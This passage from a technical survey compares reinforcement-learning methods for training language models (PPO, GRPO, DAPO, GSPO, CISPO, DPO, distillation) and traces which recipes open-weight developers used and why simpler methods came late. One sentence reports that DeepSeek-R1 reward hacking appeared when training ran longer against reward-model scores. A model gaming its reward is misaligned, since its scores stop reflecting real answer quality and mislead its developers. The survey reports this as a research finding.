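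The terminal results are the least certain because each comes from one training seed, and the error estimates reflect only repeated testing of the finished model. Chaudhry's repeated GRPO runs varied enough from seed to seed that a lead of 3 to 6 points could be partly luck. Still, both versions of PPO led at both smaller batch sizes and also on a separate set of validation tasks.

The critics were also given the reference solution in mathematics and, on terminal tasks, the hidden tests that graded the agent. Removing the reference solution changed validation accuracy in mathematics by less than a point. The team didn't repeat that check on terminal tasks, where access to the tests may matter more.

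### What the critic saves and costs

On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and it used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent pretraining a critic that all the PPO runs shared. With pretraining included, training a single model with PPO would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

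At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO instead matches PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is worthwhile when the compute budget is small. This is nearly the opposite of the usual reason for dropping the critic, which was to save resources. A critic takes more memory but can reduce sampling. Sampling made up about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on the terminal tasks, not counting the machines on which the agents ran their commands.

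These tests used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, one for each kind of task. Nobody has yet shown where the crossover point is for a model a hundred times larger.

### DAPO and the repairs to GRPO

GRPO has needed fixes too. *DAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, applied GRPO as published to Qwen2.5-32B, and the model scored 30 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model without disclosing every detail. *DAPO* made a series of changes to GRPO and published the code and data.

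| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| plus ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| plus a higher upper clipping threshold | 38 |
| plus a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| plus equal weight for every token | 42 |
| plus replacing groups with equal rewards | 50 |

The first change excludes from training any answer that runs into the length limit, because such answers count as wrong even when their reasoning is sound. The later penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to its full size at 20,480, so long answers are penalized before they reach the limit.

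Raising the upper clipping threshold to 0.28, as in RAFT++, kept the answers varied. Without this change, the answers within a group had become nearly identical. Weighting every token equally removes the division by answer length that Liu and colleagues criticised. This weighting added only one point, but the team found that it made training steadier.

Replacing groups whose answers were all right or all wrong brought the largest gain, 8 points. As the model improves, more prompts get only right answers, so without replacements a growing part of each batch would be wasted. The gain listed for each step depends on the order in which the steps were added, so the 8 points don't measure what this step would add on its own.

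*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO discards the hardest prompts along with the easiest. DAPO samples a group of 16 answers per prompt, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time will produce no correct answer in 85% of groups. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes sampling more answers to such prompts, which would recover some of the training signal but require more computation.

### GSPO and CISPO

Training can also collapse, which is a worse failure than a low score. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO runs on very large models at Alibaba broke down and often could not be recovered, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

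They blame the ratio of new to old probability that GRPO inherited from PPO. The ratio can correct for outdated samples when averaged over many of them, but GRPO applies it to the single token sampled at each position, where it mostly adds noise. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. After one update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text had changed, so the two probabilities in the ratio came from partly different networks. *What Broke & Why* describes a GRPO run on such a model that failed at step 10.

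Zheng and colleagues had previously dealt with this by recording the old model's choice of experts and forcing the new one to repeat it, at a cost in memory and communication. GSPO instead uses one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely, but $s$ is only 1.01. That is still far outside GSPO's limits, which allow $s$ to rise by 0.04% or fall by 0.03%. Once $s$ passes a limit, the answer no longer contributes to updates that would push it further in the same direction. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. It still learned faster on the 30-billion-parameter model, even though the GRPO run had the help of recorded expert choices.

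The averaged ratio also differs from the exact correction for outdated samples, which would be the full ratio of 21,000. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both. The learning curves mostly overlapped, as expected, since a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004 hardly changes anything. GSPO's benefit probably comes from accepting or rejecting whole answers.

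CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), goes the other way and rejects nothing. MiniMax found that PPO's clipping silenced tokens with large updates, and it chose to cap their weight instead:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose an update has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.03, a ratio of 3. With the usual threshold, PPO gives the token no further gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 2 gives it a weight of 2. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias to reduce noise while keeping every token's gradient. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) kept the method for training agents, with a cap on the weight and no lower limit except zero. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a comparison by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO reached the highest eventual performance among recent algorithms.

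GSPO and CISPO both improve on GRPO, although GSPO discards far more tokens than GRPO and CISPO discards none. This may be because neither method discards individual tokens from an answer while training on the rest, as GRPO does.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model compute different probabilities for the same answers. If the probabilities matched, the ratio of new to old probability would be exactly 1 with one update per batch, and the trainer could leave it out.

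Developers usually sample with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as Megatron. The two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this mismatch to different low-level code, different numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where the two programs, running identical weights, gave the highest probability to different tokens. If the trainer gives every token in a 4,000-token answer 1.001 times the probability that the sampler does, it gives the whole answer about 55 times the probability, though in practice many of the differences cancel.

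The standard correction brings back a ratio, this time the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. A token that the sampler gave a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives 0.45 gets a weight of 0.9. Because a few extreme ratios can dominate an update, practitioners usually limit them. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) compares several ways to do this, including capping each token's weight and rejecting whole answers. Wei and colleagues used a rule called IcePop, which ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, in their case 0.5 to 5.

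Token weights correct for how likely the sampler was to choose each token given the earlier text, but not for how likely it was to produce that earlier text. Correcting for both means multiplying the token ratios together, and the product is very noisy for long answers. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate small disagreements because it averages over the answer, which might let trainers use the sampler's probabilities directly, but they don't test this.

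### Was the critic unnecessary?

PPO has a critic and still needs most of the repairs made to GRPO. VAPO, a version of PPO, lost 14 points without the higher clipping threshold and 7 without equal weight for every token. Mismatch between the sampler and the trainer affects any method that samples, and Wei and colleagues applied IcePop to both PPO and GRPO. Of the problems above, only the problem of groups with equal rewards comes directly from using a group average as the baseline. Most of the others come from long answers, large models and several updates per batch.

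The evidence supports using a critic only under some conditions. A critic was unnecessary for the short replies on which Ahmadian and colleagues tested it, and is still unnecessary for mathematics problems with answers of a few thousand tokens if the trainer can generate several hundred to a thousand answers per update. It can justify the memory it uses when each attempt is long and takes a lot of compute, and the batch has to be small. Even then it needs pretraining and carefully chosen settings, because the ordinary PPO critic of 2022 would have made long reasoning worse.

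## What the published recipes of released models used

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish a technical report on the training. Unlike controlled experiments, these reports show which methods developers chose for the models they released, and approximately when those choices changed. Developers rarely reported using critics by 2025, after a decline that began in 2023, but some used them again for agents in 2026. DPO and rejection sampling also spread, mostly as extra stages alongside reinforcement learning.

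### Thirteen recipes

In this table, rejection sampling means fine-tuning on selected answers from the model or from another model trained from the same base. "No" means the developer's description doesn't mention that part.

| Date | Model | Source of preference signal | Reinforcement learning | Critic | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | reward model | PPO | yes | no |
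| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | two reward models | PPO, in the last round | yes | yes |
| October 2023 | Zephyr-β (Hugging Face) | DPO | none | no | no |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | DPO | none | no | no |
| December 2023 | Mixtral Instruct (Mistral) | DPO | none | no | no |
| February 2024 | Gemma (Google) | reward model | a variant of REINFORCE | no | no |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | DPO | none | no | yes |
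| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | DPO | PPO | yes | no |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | reward model | GRPO | no | yes |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | reward models, in the last stage | GRPO | no | yes |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI) | DPO | a modified GRPO | no | no |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | the model itself as judge | GRPO, then distillation | no | no |
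| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, agent training only (Z.ai) | not applicable | SAO | yes | not applicable |

OpenAI used a form of rejection sampling, with people as the scorers, in a commercial model before ChatGPT. According to its documentation, the company trained text-davinci-002, one of its main commercial models in 2022, with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had given the top score. It trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

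Llama 2-Chat also combined rejection sampling with PPO. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons and trained a series of improved versions. It used rejection sampling alone up to the fourth version, then added PPO to this simpler method for the last version. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on the selected answers.

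According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community began to move away from critics with DeepSeek-R1. They list three reasons that developers gave: critics used more memory, complicated the code and produced unreliable value estimates. Only the last concerns the quality of training, so developers could have adopted GRPO for the other two even if it had trained models slightly less well.

The thirteen rows are also not independent, because some of the same people and teams worked on several of the recipes. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists Zephyr, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 among his own projects, so four of the six DPO recipes share a contributor. DeepSeek accounts for three of the four GRPO recipes. A team with working code and tested settings has good reason to reuse them, whether or not another method would do better.

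### DPO after Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023. According to Lambert, users adopted it after a short delay while they worked out which data and settings it needed. Their main discovery was that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). DPO began to spread that October with Zephyr-β, a 7-billion-parameter model.

The Zephyr team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations. They then took about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models. GPT-4 had rated the answers, so no one had to label anything by hand. For each prompt, the team used the top-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

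The peak learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning and $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO, 40 times lower. The original DPO experiments had already used $10^{-6}$ by default. Users had to stop carrying over learning rates from ordinary fine-tuning. DPO probably needs a lower rate because its loss has no target to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its target, but in DPO, large steps can quickly make both answers in a pair much less likely.

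Zephyr-β scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size, scored 6.86. A small team trained Zephyr without a reward model, reinforcement learning or its own human labels. The result doesn't show that DPO is better than PPO, because the two models had different bases and different data. GPT-4 had also rated the answers in Zephyr's training data, so DPO had in effect trained Zephyr to write answers that GPT-4 would rate highly on the test.

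A month later, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, used the same learning rate for a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2. Mistral followed with Mixtral Instruct, and Lambert also lists Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. He thinks DPO's most important effect was to make experimenting easier. In his view, reinforcement learning always gave slightly better results, but DPO let developers try new data much faster, and data mattered more.

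Not every recipe used a very low learning rate for DPO. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives $10^{-5}$ for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. But Meta also changed the DPO loss, adding an imitation term on the preferred answer and leaving formatting tokens out of the comparison. Those tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so the original loss pushed their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this was why its models sometimes repeated themselves or stopped abruptly.

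### What DPO displaced at Meta and elsewhere

Meta offers the best-documented case of a developer dropping PPO. When it released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it listed supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as its post-training methods. The July report on Llama 3.1 lists the same methods except PPO. Meta said that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. It published no figures for that comparison, so outsiders can't tell how well it had tuned PPO.

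Llama 3.1 used DPO but still needed a reward model. In each of six rounds, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. The model was then trained with DPO on preference pairs, including new ones that people had labelled from recent models' answers. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model in preference training, but Meta kept one to select fine-tuning data. The repeated rounds also supplied much of the fresh data that DPO lacks when it uses a fixed dataset.

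The Allen Institute for AI adopted recipes that run DPO before reinforcement learning. The team trained Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. The last stage reintroduced a critic, which the team initialized from a reward model. In early 2025 the institute released Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter update that replaced PPO with GRPO. It scored higher, but the team had also tuned the settings further, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Olmo 3 Think kept the three-stage order, with a modified GRPO at the end.

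### How DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO and rejection sampling

DeepSeek-R1 is the model most closely associated with GRPO, but GRPO was only part of its training. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3, with rewards for correct answers and for the required format. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and often switched between languages. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes its role as seeding reasoning behaviour for the full run, which had four stages:

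1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base on several thousand long, readable solutions.
2. It applied GRPO to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It applied GRPO again, now on both reasoning problems and general requests.

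In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the original V3 base instead of the second-stage model it had trained with GRPO. It kept only that model's answers, to use as training data. STaR had also restarted from its pretrained model. Restarting let DeepSeek filter out answers with unwanted traits, such as mixed languages and long unbroken paragraphs, and combine reasoning with ordinary skills in one training set.

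GRPO raised the success rate on hard problems, including many that the base model would rarely have solved, which gave rejection sampling more good answers to collect into a clean data set. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen base of the same size trained directly with GRPO.

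In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models' scores in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, according to the version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025. Training longer against those scores led to reward hacking, meaning higher scores without better answers.

That version also compares PPO with GRPO, which most technical reports don't do. On a smaller DeepSeek model and the MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the common setting $\lambda=0.95$ but came close with $\lambda=1$. The Cohere experiments on short replies had also favored $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek's evidence supports using GRPO to get the results of a well-tuned PPO without the second network, but not the stronger belief, common after R1, that GRPO is what made the model reason well.

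### GLM-5.2 and the critic's return

GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the clearest 2026 case of a released model trained with a critic. Z.ai first released it on 13 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026). The following month, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) described the algorithm, SAO, and reported that Z.ai had used it to train GLM-5.2 as an agent.

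The critic returned partly because of scheduling. Large training systems increasingly work asynchronously, updating the policy as attempts arrive instead of waiting for a whole batch. GRPO can't use an attempt until the rest of its group has finished. If one attempt in ten runs very long, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one such attempt. The finished attempts in those groups wait while the policy keeps changing, so they are out of date by the time training uses them.

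SAO makes one attempt per prompt and trains on it immediately. Because there is no group of attempts to average, Hou and colleagues get the baseline from a critic. They pretrain the critic on a large set of attempts and update it twice for every policy update. They also freeze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because they had made its training unstable. When computing advantages, they skip text returned by the agent's tools, since the policy didn't write it.

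SAO also changes the clipping. Its rule, much like IcePop's, drops any token whose probabilities under the trainer and the sampler differ too much. *GLM-5* (2026) had already described this rule in February. Hou and colleagues also tested the rule with GRPO, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python. Every method used 128 attempts per update.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
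|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its row gives the last scores before the collapse. Most of the improvement comes from the clipping, which needs no critic. Using single attempts with a well-trained critic adds about 4 points on each test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO with the same clipping solved 27.0%. The difference of 14 tasks could be due to chance.

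In tests by Wei and colleagues, PPO clearly outperformed GRPO on terminal tasks at the same batch size of 128. The SAO results don't show whether PPO would keep that lead with several thousand attempts per update.

SAO is harder to reproduce than GRPO because its critic is not public. *Li2SAO* (2026) tested a light version whose critic was not pretrained. This version did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on agent tasks, and it fell far behind early in training, when its critic was still poorly trained. The proposed fix uses a group average until the critic has improved, then switches to single attempts. Bringing back the critic therefore complicated the algorithm further, by requiring GRPO as a warm-up.

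*T1* (2026) describes training a command-line agent using ordinary PPO with a critic as large as the policy. In a warm-up run, T1's developers train both networks for one pass through a set of tasks, then keep only the critic for the main run. With $\lambda=1$, the critic serves only as a baseline. Both T1 and GLM-5.2's agent training involve long, many-turn attempts at tasks, which fits the experimental evidence, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

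### Specialist teachers and one student

Many recipes became more complex even as the algorithms became simpler. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced a three-stage method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer fine-tunes a general model, trains several copies of it into specialists in fields such as mathematics or programming, and then trains a single student to match all of them. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the later models trained this way.

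The student learns from its own answers. It writes an answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and the mathematics teacher gives its probability for each token the student wrote. In the cheap version of the method, each token's advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the advantage is 1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −1.61. This is a policy gradient in which the teacher, an already trained specialist, replaces PPO's critic in assigning credit to each token. The teacher is a better guide than most critics because it can already do the task, but someone has to train it first.

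Xiaomi's report contrasts this method, which trains the student on its own answers, with two older ones, which average the specialists' weights or train on a fixed data set of their answers. DeepSeek-V3 used the fixed-data method, with rejection sampling from its specialists. The reason for switching to the student's own answers is the same as for switching from offline to online DPO. The student's own answers contain many of its typical mistakes, which are rare in a fixed set of expert answers.

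*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a recipe. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist and then trained it with GRPO, keeping the settings close to those of its earlier models. It then distilled more than ten of these specialists into one student. With two stages per specialist and the final distillation, the recipe involves more than twenty training runs, compared with three stages for InstructGPT. DeepSeek writes that distillation "entirely replaced" a stage of reinforcement learning on all fields at once. GRPO had simplified PPO by removing its critic, but in this stage a more elaborate method replaced GRPO. DeepSeek argues that distillation largely avoids the loss of skill that comes with merging weights or mixing fields in one run, but its account of the method includes no side-by-side test.

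DeepSeek also found the per-token estimate above too noisy, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at every position over the entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that dropping the alternative tokens could do more harm with many specialist teachers than with a single teacher. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a smaller engineering model with four teachers, uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats the rest as one group.

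DeepSeek-V4's training system has to manage more than ten teachers, each possibly with trillions of parameters, whereas early RLHF seemed heavy because it kept four networks in memory. The system keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. For each token, it saves the vector from the teacher's last layer, which has 7,168 numbers in the larger V4 model, and later recomputes the 128,000 scores from it instead of storing them.

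DeepSeek's V4 did drop one network, the separate reward model that gives each answer a single number. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DPO had also removed the separate reward model, but by algebra rather than by having the policy judge answers. V4's approach needs few human labels but uses computation to write each judgment.

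Some developers have used recipes with few stages, though these can still need a very large system to run. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, describes two phases, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to one large, unified reinforcement-learning run. According to Microsoft AI (2026), MAI-Thinking-1 learned both to reason and to respond during its reinforcement-learning phase.

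### More computing for reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took under 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Lambert compares three later models by GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
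| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 400% |

The American company Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam's reinforcement learning used about 50 times as many GPU-hours as R1's, on much faster processors. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts, averaging no more than about four minutes of processor time each.

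The figure for Inkling 2 Small is the least certain. Thinking Machines Lab stated how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used, so Lambert estimated about 1,500. The true number would have to exceed 6,100 for pretraining to match reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning probably did use more GPU-hours, even if the estimated ratio is wrong. GPU-hours also exaggerate the change, because processors often do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when training. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of the hours.

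Two models can't represent the whole industry, but an outside estimate is consistent with them. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert cites, puts post-training at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for later quarters are estimates, and the percentages are shares of all the two companies' computing, including serving customers, so they aren't comparable with the ratios for single models.

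Longer attempts account for much of the growth. In one day of a Microsoft production run, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Many tasks also need a language model to grade the attempts. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab used an agent that assessed both how the model had approached a coding task and whether the code passed its tests. Safety monitoring also adds computation, which OpenAI estimated in August 2026 at about 20% of the inference computation it covered.

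Sampling on this scale creates problems that no change to the loss function can fix. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job at any time. Restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would be easy, but it would fill the training data with short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and teach the policy to write them. The system that *DeepSeek-V4* describes therefore records every token as the model generates it and resumes each answer where it stopped. Another part runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once, in which agents can try out commands.

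### Replaced or joined

From 2025 onwards, published recipes for chat and single-answer reasoning can fairly be said to have replaced PPO's critic, but this is no longer true of recipes for long agent tasks. DPO replaced reinforcement learning in Zephyr, Tülu 2, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, but Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used both, with DPO before the final reinforcement learning run. Rejection sampling was mostly used alongside other methods. It came before PPO in Llama 2-Chat, before DPO in Llama 3.1 and between two rounds of GRPO in DeepSeek-R1.

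These judgments cover only developers that publish their recipes. OpenAI and Anthropic began with actor-critic training, and neither has published a full recipe for its recent models. Lambert says the latest GPT models were trained with multi-teacher distillation, but only in passing and without a source. The public record would look much the same if the largest laboratories had kept using PPO throughout. They had the engineers to make a critic work and enough memory to hold one, so the choices of open-weight developers are a poor guide to theirs.

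## Why the simpler methods came late: the historical record

Nearly all the mathematics behind the simpler methods had been published before OpenAI trained InstructGPT, some of it decades earlier. The length of the delay depends on which result one counts from. DPO, critic-free training and rejection sampling also have different histories, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the others.

### Dates and delays

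The oldest part of these simpler methods is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in May 1992. In 2007, Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published reward-weighted regression, a method for controlling robots. Rafailov and colleagues trace the closed-form policy behind DPO to that paper, a 2019 successor, and two language-model papers from 2022 and 2023.

Three more ingredients appeared in 2017. Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players, OpenAI published PPO, and expert iteration taught a network to play Hex. The baseline in RLOO came from work on a different problem. Kool, van Hoof and Welling used it in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019) to train a model that plans routes for a travelling salesman. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), they credited the formula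 to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

OpenAI applied RLHF to a language model in September 2019 and described InstructGPT in March 2022. DPO followed on 29 May 2023, and GRPO and RLOO for language models both appeared in February 2024.

| Method | Counting from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | closed-form policy in robotics, 2007 | about 16 years |
| DPO | learning from comparisons, and PPO, mid-2017 | about 6 years |
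| DPO | RLHF on a language model, September 2019 | 3 years 8 months |
| DPO | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 14 months |
| GRPO and RLOO | REINFORCE, May 1992 | nearly 32 years |
| GRPO and RLOO | leave-one-out baseline, 2016 | about 8 years |
| GRPO and RLOO | RLHF on a language model, September 2019 | 4 years 5 months |
| GRPO and RLOO | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 23 months |

Rejection sampling is not in the table because OpenAI was already selling a model trained with a form of it in 2022.

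The delays counted from 1992 and 2007 mean little, because nobody had a chat model to train then. Counting from 2017 also overstates the delay, because nobody had yet used the pipeline on text. The 14-month figure is fair for researchers who took an interest in RLHF only after InstructGPT. Many became interested later still, when ChatGPT came out, six months before DPO. DPO's delay from 2019 is the hardest to explain, because by then one team had every part of the method.

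### The closed-form policy in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues published all the components of DPO in one paper: a loss that fits a reward model to human choices, a reward with a KL penalty, and the formula for the policy that maximizes that reward. They used the formula only to check how well PPO was doing.

The check used a small model with 124 million parameters and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence. After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below this maximum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

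They could run this check only when the policy stayed near the reference model, because the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence. One of their experiments with human labels had a target divergence of 10, for which the check would have needed on the order of $e^{10}$, or 22,000, continuations per prompt. Anyone who considered computing the formula would have found it impractical. Rafailov and colleagues cite the two later language-model papers for the same problem, the amount of computation needed to estimate $Z$.

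The missing step was to solve the formula for the reward and put the result into the preference loss. It would have worked in 2019 without any changes. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations, and modelled the probability of choosing continuation $b$ as

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Adding $\beta\log Z(x)$ to all four rewards multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so $Z$ cancels just as it does for pairs.

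The DPO paper's statement of contributions says that Archit Sharma started a discussion about replacing PPO with weighted regression, the family of methods that includes Peters and Schaal's. Rafael Rafailov proposed reward models that work token by token, as language models do, in discussions with Eric Mitchell, and then derived the DPO loss. DPO therefore came out of a deliberate search for an alternative to PPO, whereas Ziegler and colleagues, who had the same formula, were trying to show that RLHF could work on language at all.

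### Critic-free training on captions and dialogue

Critic-free training was already common in another part of language research. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) used REINFORCE to train models that describe pictures. The model writes one caption by sampling and another with the decoding method it will use after training, usually choosing the most likely word at each step. An automatic metric scores both captions, and the second caption's score is the baseline. If the sampled caption scores 1.1 and the other scores 0.9, the sampled caption's advantage is 0.2.

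RLOO with two answers is very similar to the captioning paper's method, except that it samples both answers and trains on both. The captioning paper gave the same reason for leaving out the critic, that a second network is difficult to train, seven years before Ahmadian and colleagues made their case for chat models.

By 2020, self-critical sequence training had become the standard way to train captioning models, according to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020). Researchers had also used it for summarisation, reading comprehension and speech recognition, and its baseline had done better than the learned baselines more common in reinforcement learning.

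Imitating only good answers has an equally long history. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) compared two ways for a question-answering model to learn from a teacher's rewards. One was REINFORCE, with a linear regression to predict the reward. The other was to imitate only the answers the teacher had marked correct, which is the central idea of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues cite further work from 2018 that turned rewards into supervised training examples.

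Goedecke makes a similar point about GRPO in *We are in the "gentleman scientist" era of AI research*. GRPO's baseline has precedents from 1992 and 2016, so the discovery in 2024 was that an old idea works very well on large language models. This describes the critic-free methods fairly, but it fits DPO less well, because nobody is known to have published the DPO loss in any field before 2023.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had probably come across critic-free training. They cite a 2017 summarisation paper by Paulus and colleagues, which *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* lists as using the captioning method. But the citation doesn't show that they evaluated that method, and they describe no test of PPO against a method without a critic.

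### Earlier failures of REINFORCE

The best argument for choosing PPO in 2019 is that REINFORCE had a poor record on text. Ahmadian and colleagues cite seven papers, dated 2016 to 2022, as evidence that REINFORCE is noisy and fails when there are many possible actions. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens at every step. With so many options, a poorly trained model rarely produces good text, so nearly all its samples earn low rewards and training has little to reinforce. In that situation, a method that reduces noise is a sensible choice.

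Ahmadian and colleagues reply that these failures involved models with random or weak starting points, unlike the pretrained models used in RLHF.

If they are right, the reason for avoiding REINFORCE had largely disappeared by the time RLHF reached language models. Ziegler and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. For about four years, strong starting models existed, but almost no one publicly tested RLHF without a critic. Researchers at the time couldn't easily have known that the old warnings no longer applied. Three of the seven papers date from 2022, the year of InstructGPT.

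The success with captions only partly weakens this explanation. Captioning researchers used the same algorithm in the same years and made it reliable by choosing a better baseline. But their task was easier, since a caption is about a sentence long and an automatic metric scores it.

Doubts about REINFORCE can't explain why DPO came late, because someone who distrusted policy gradients had more reason to look for a method without reinforcement learning.

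### PPO as an inheritance from games and robotics

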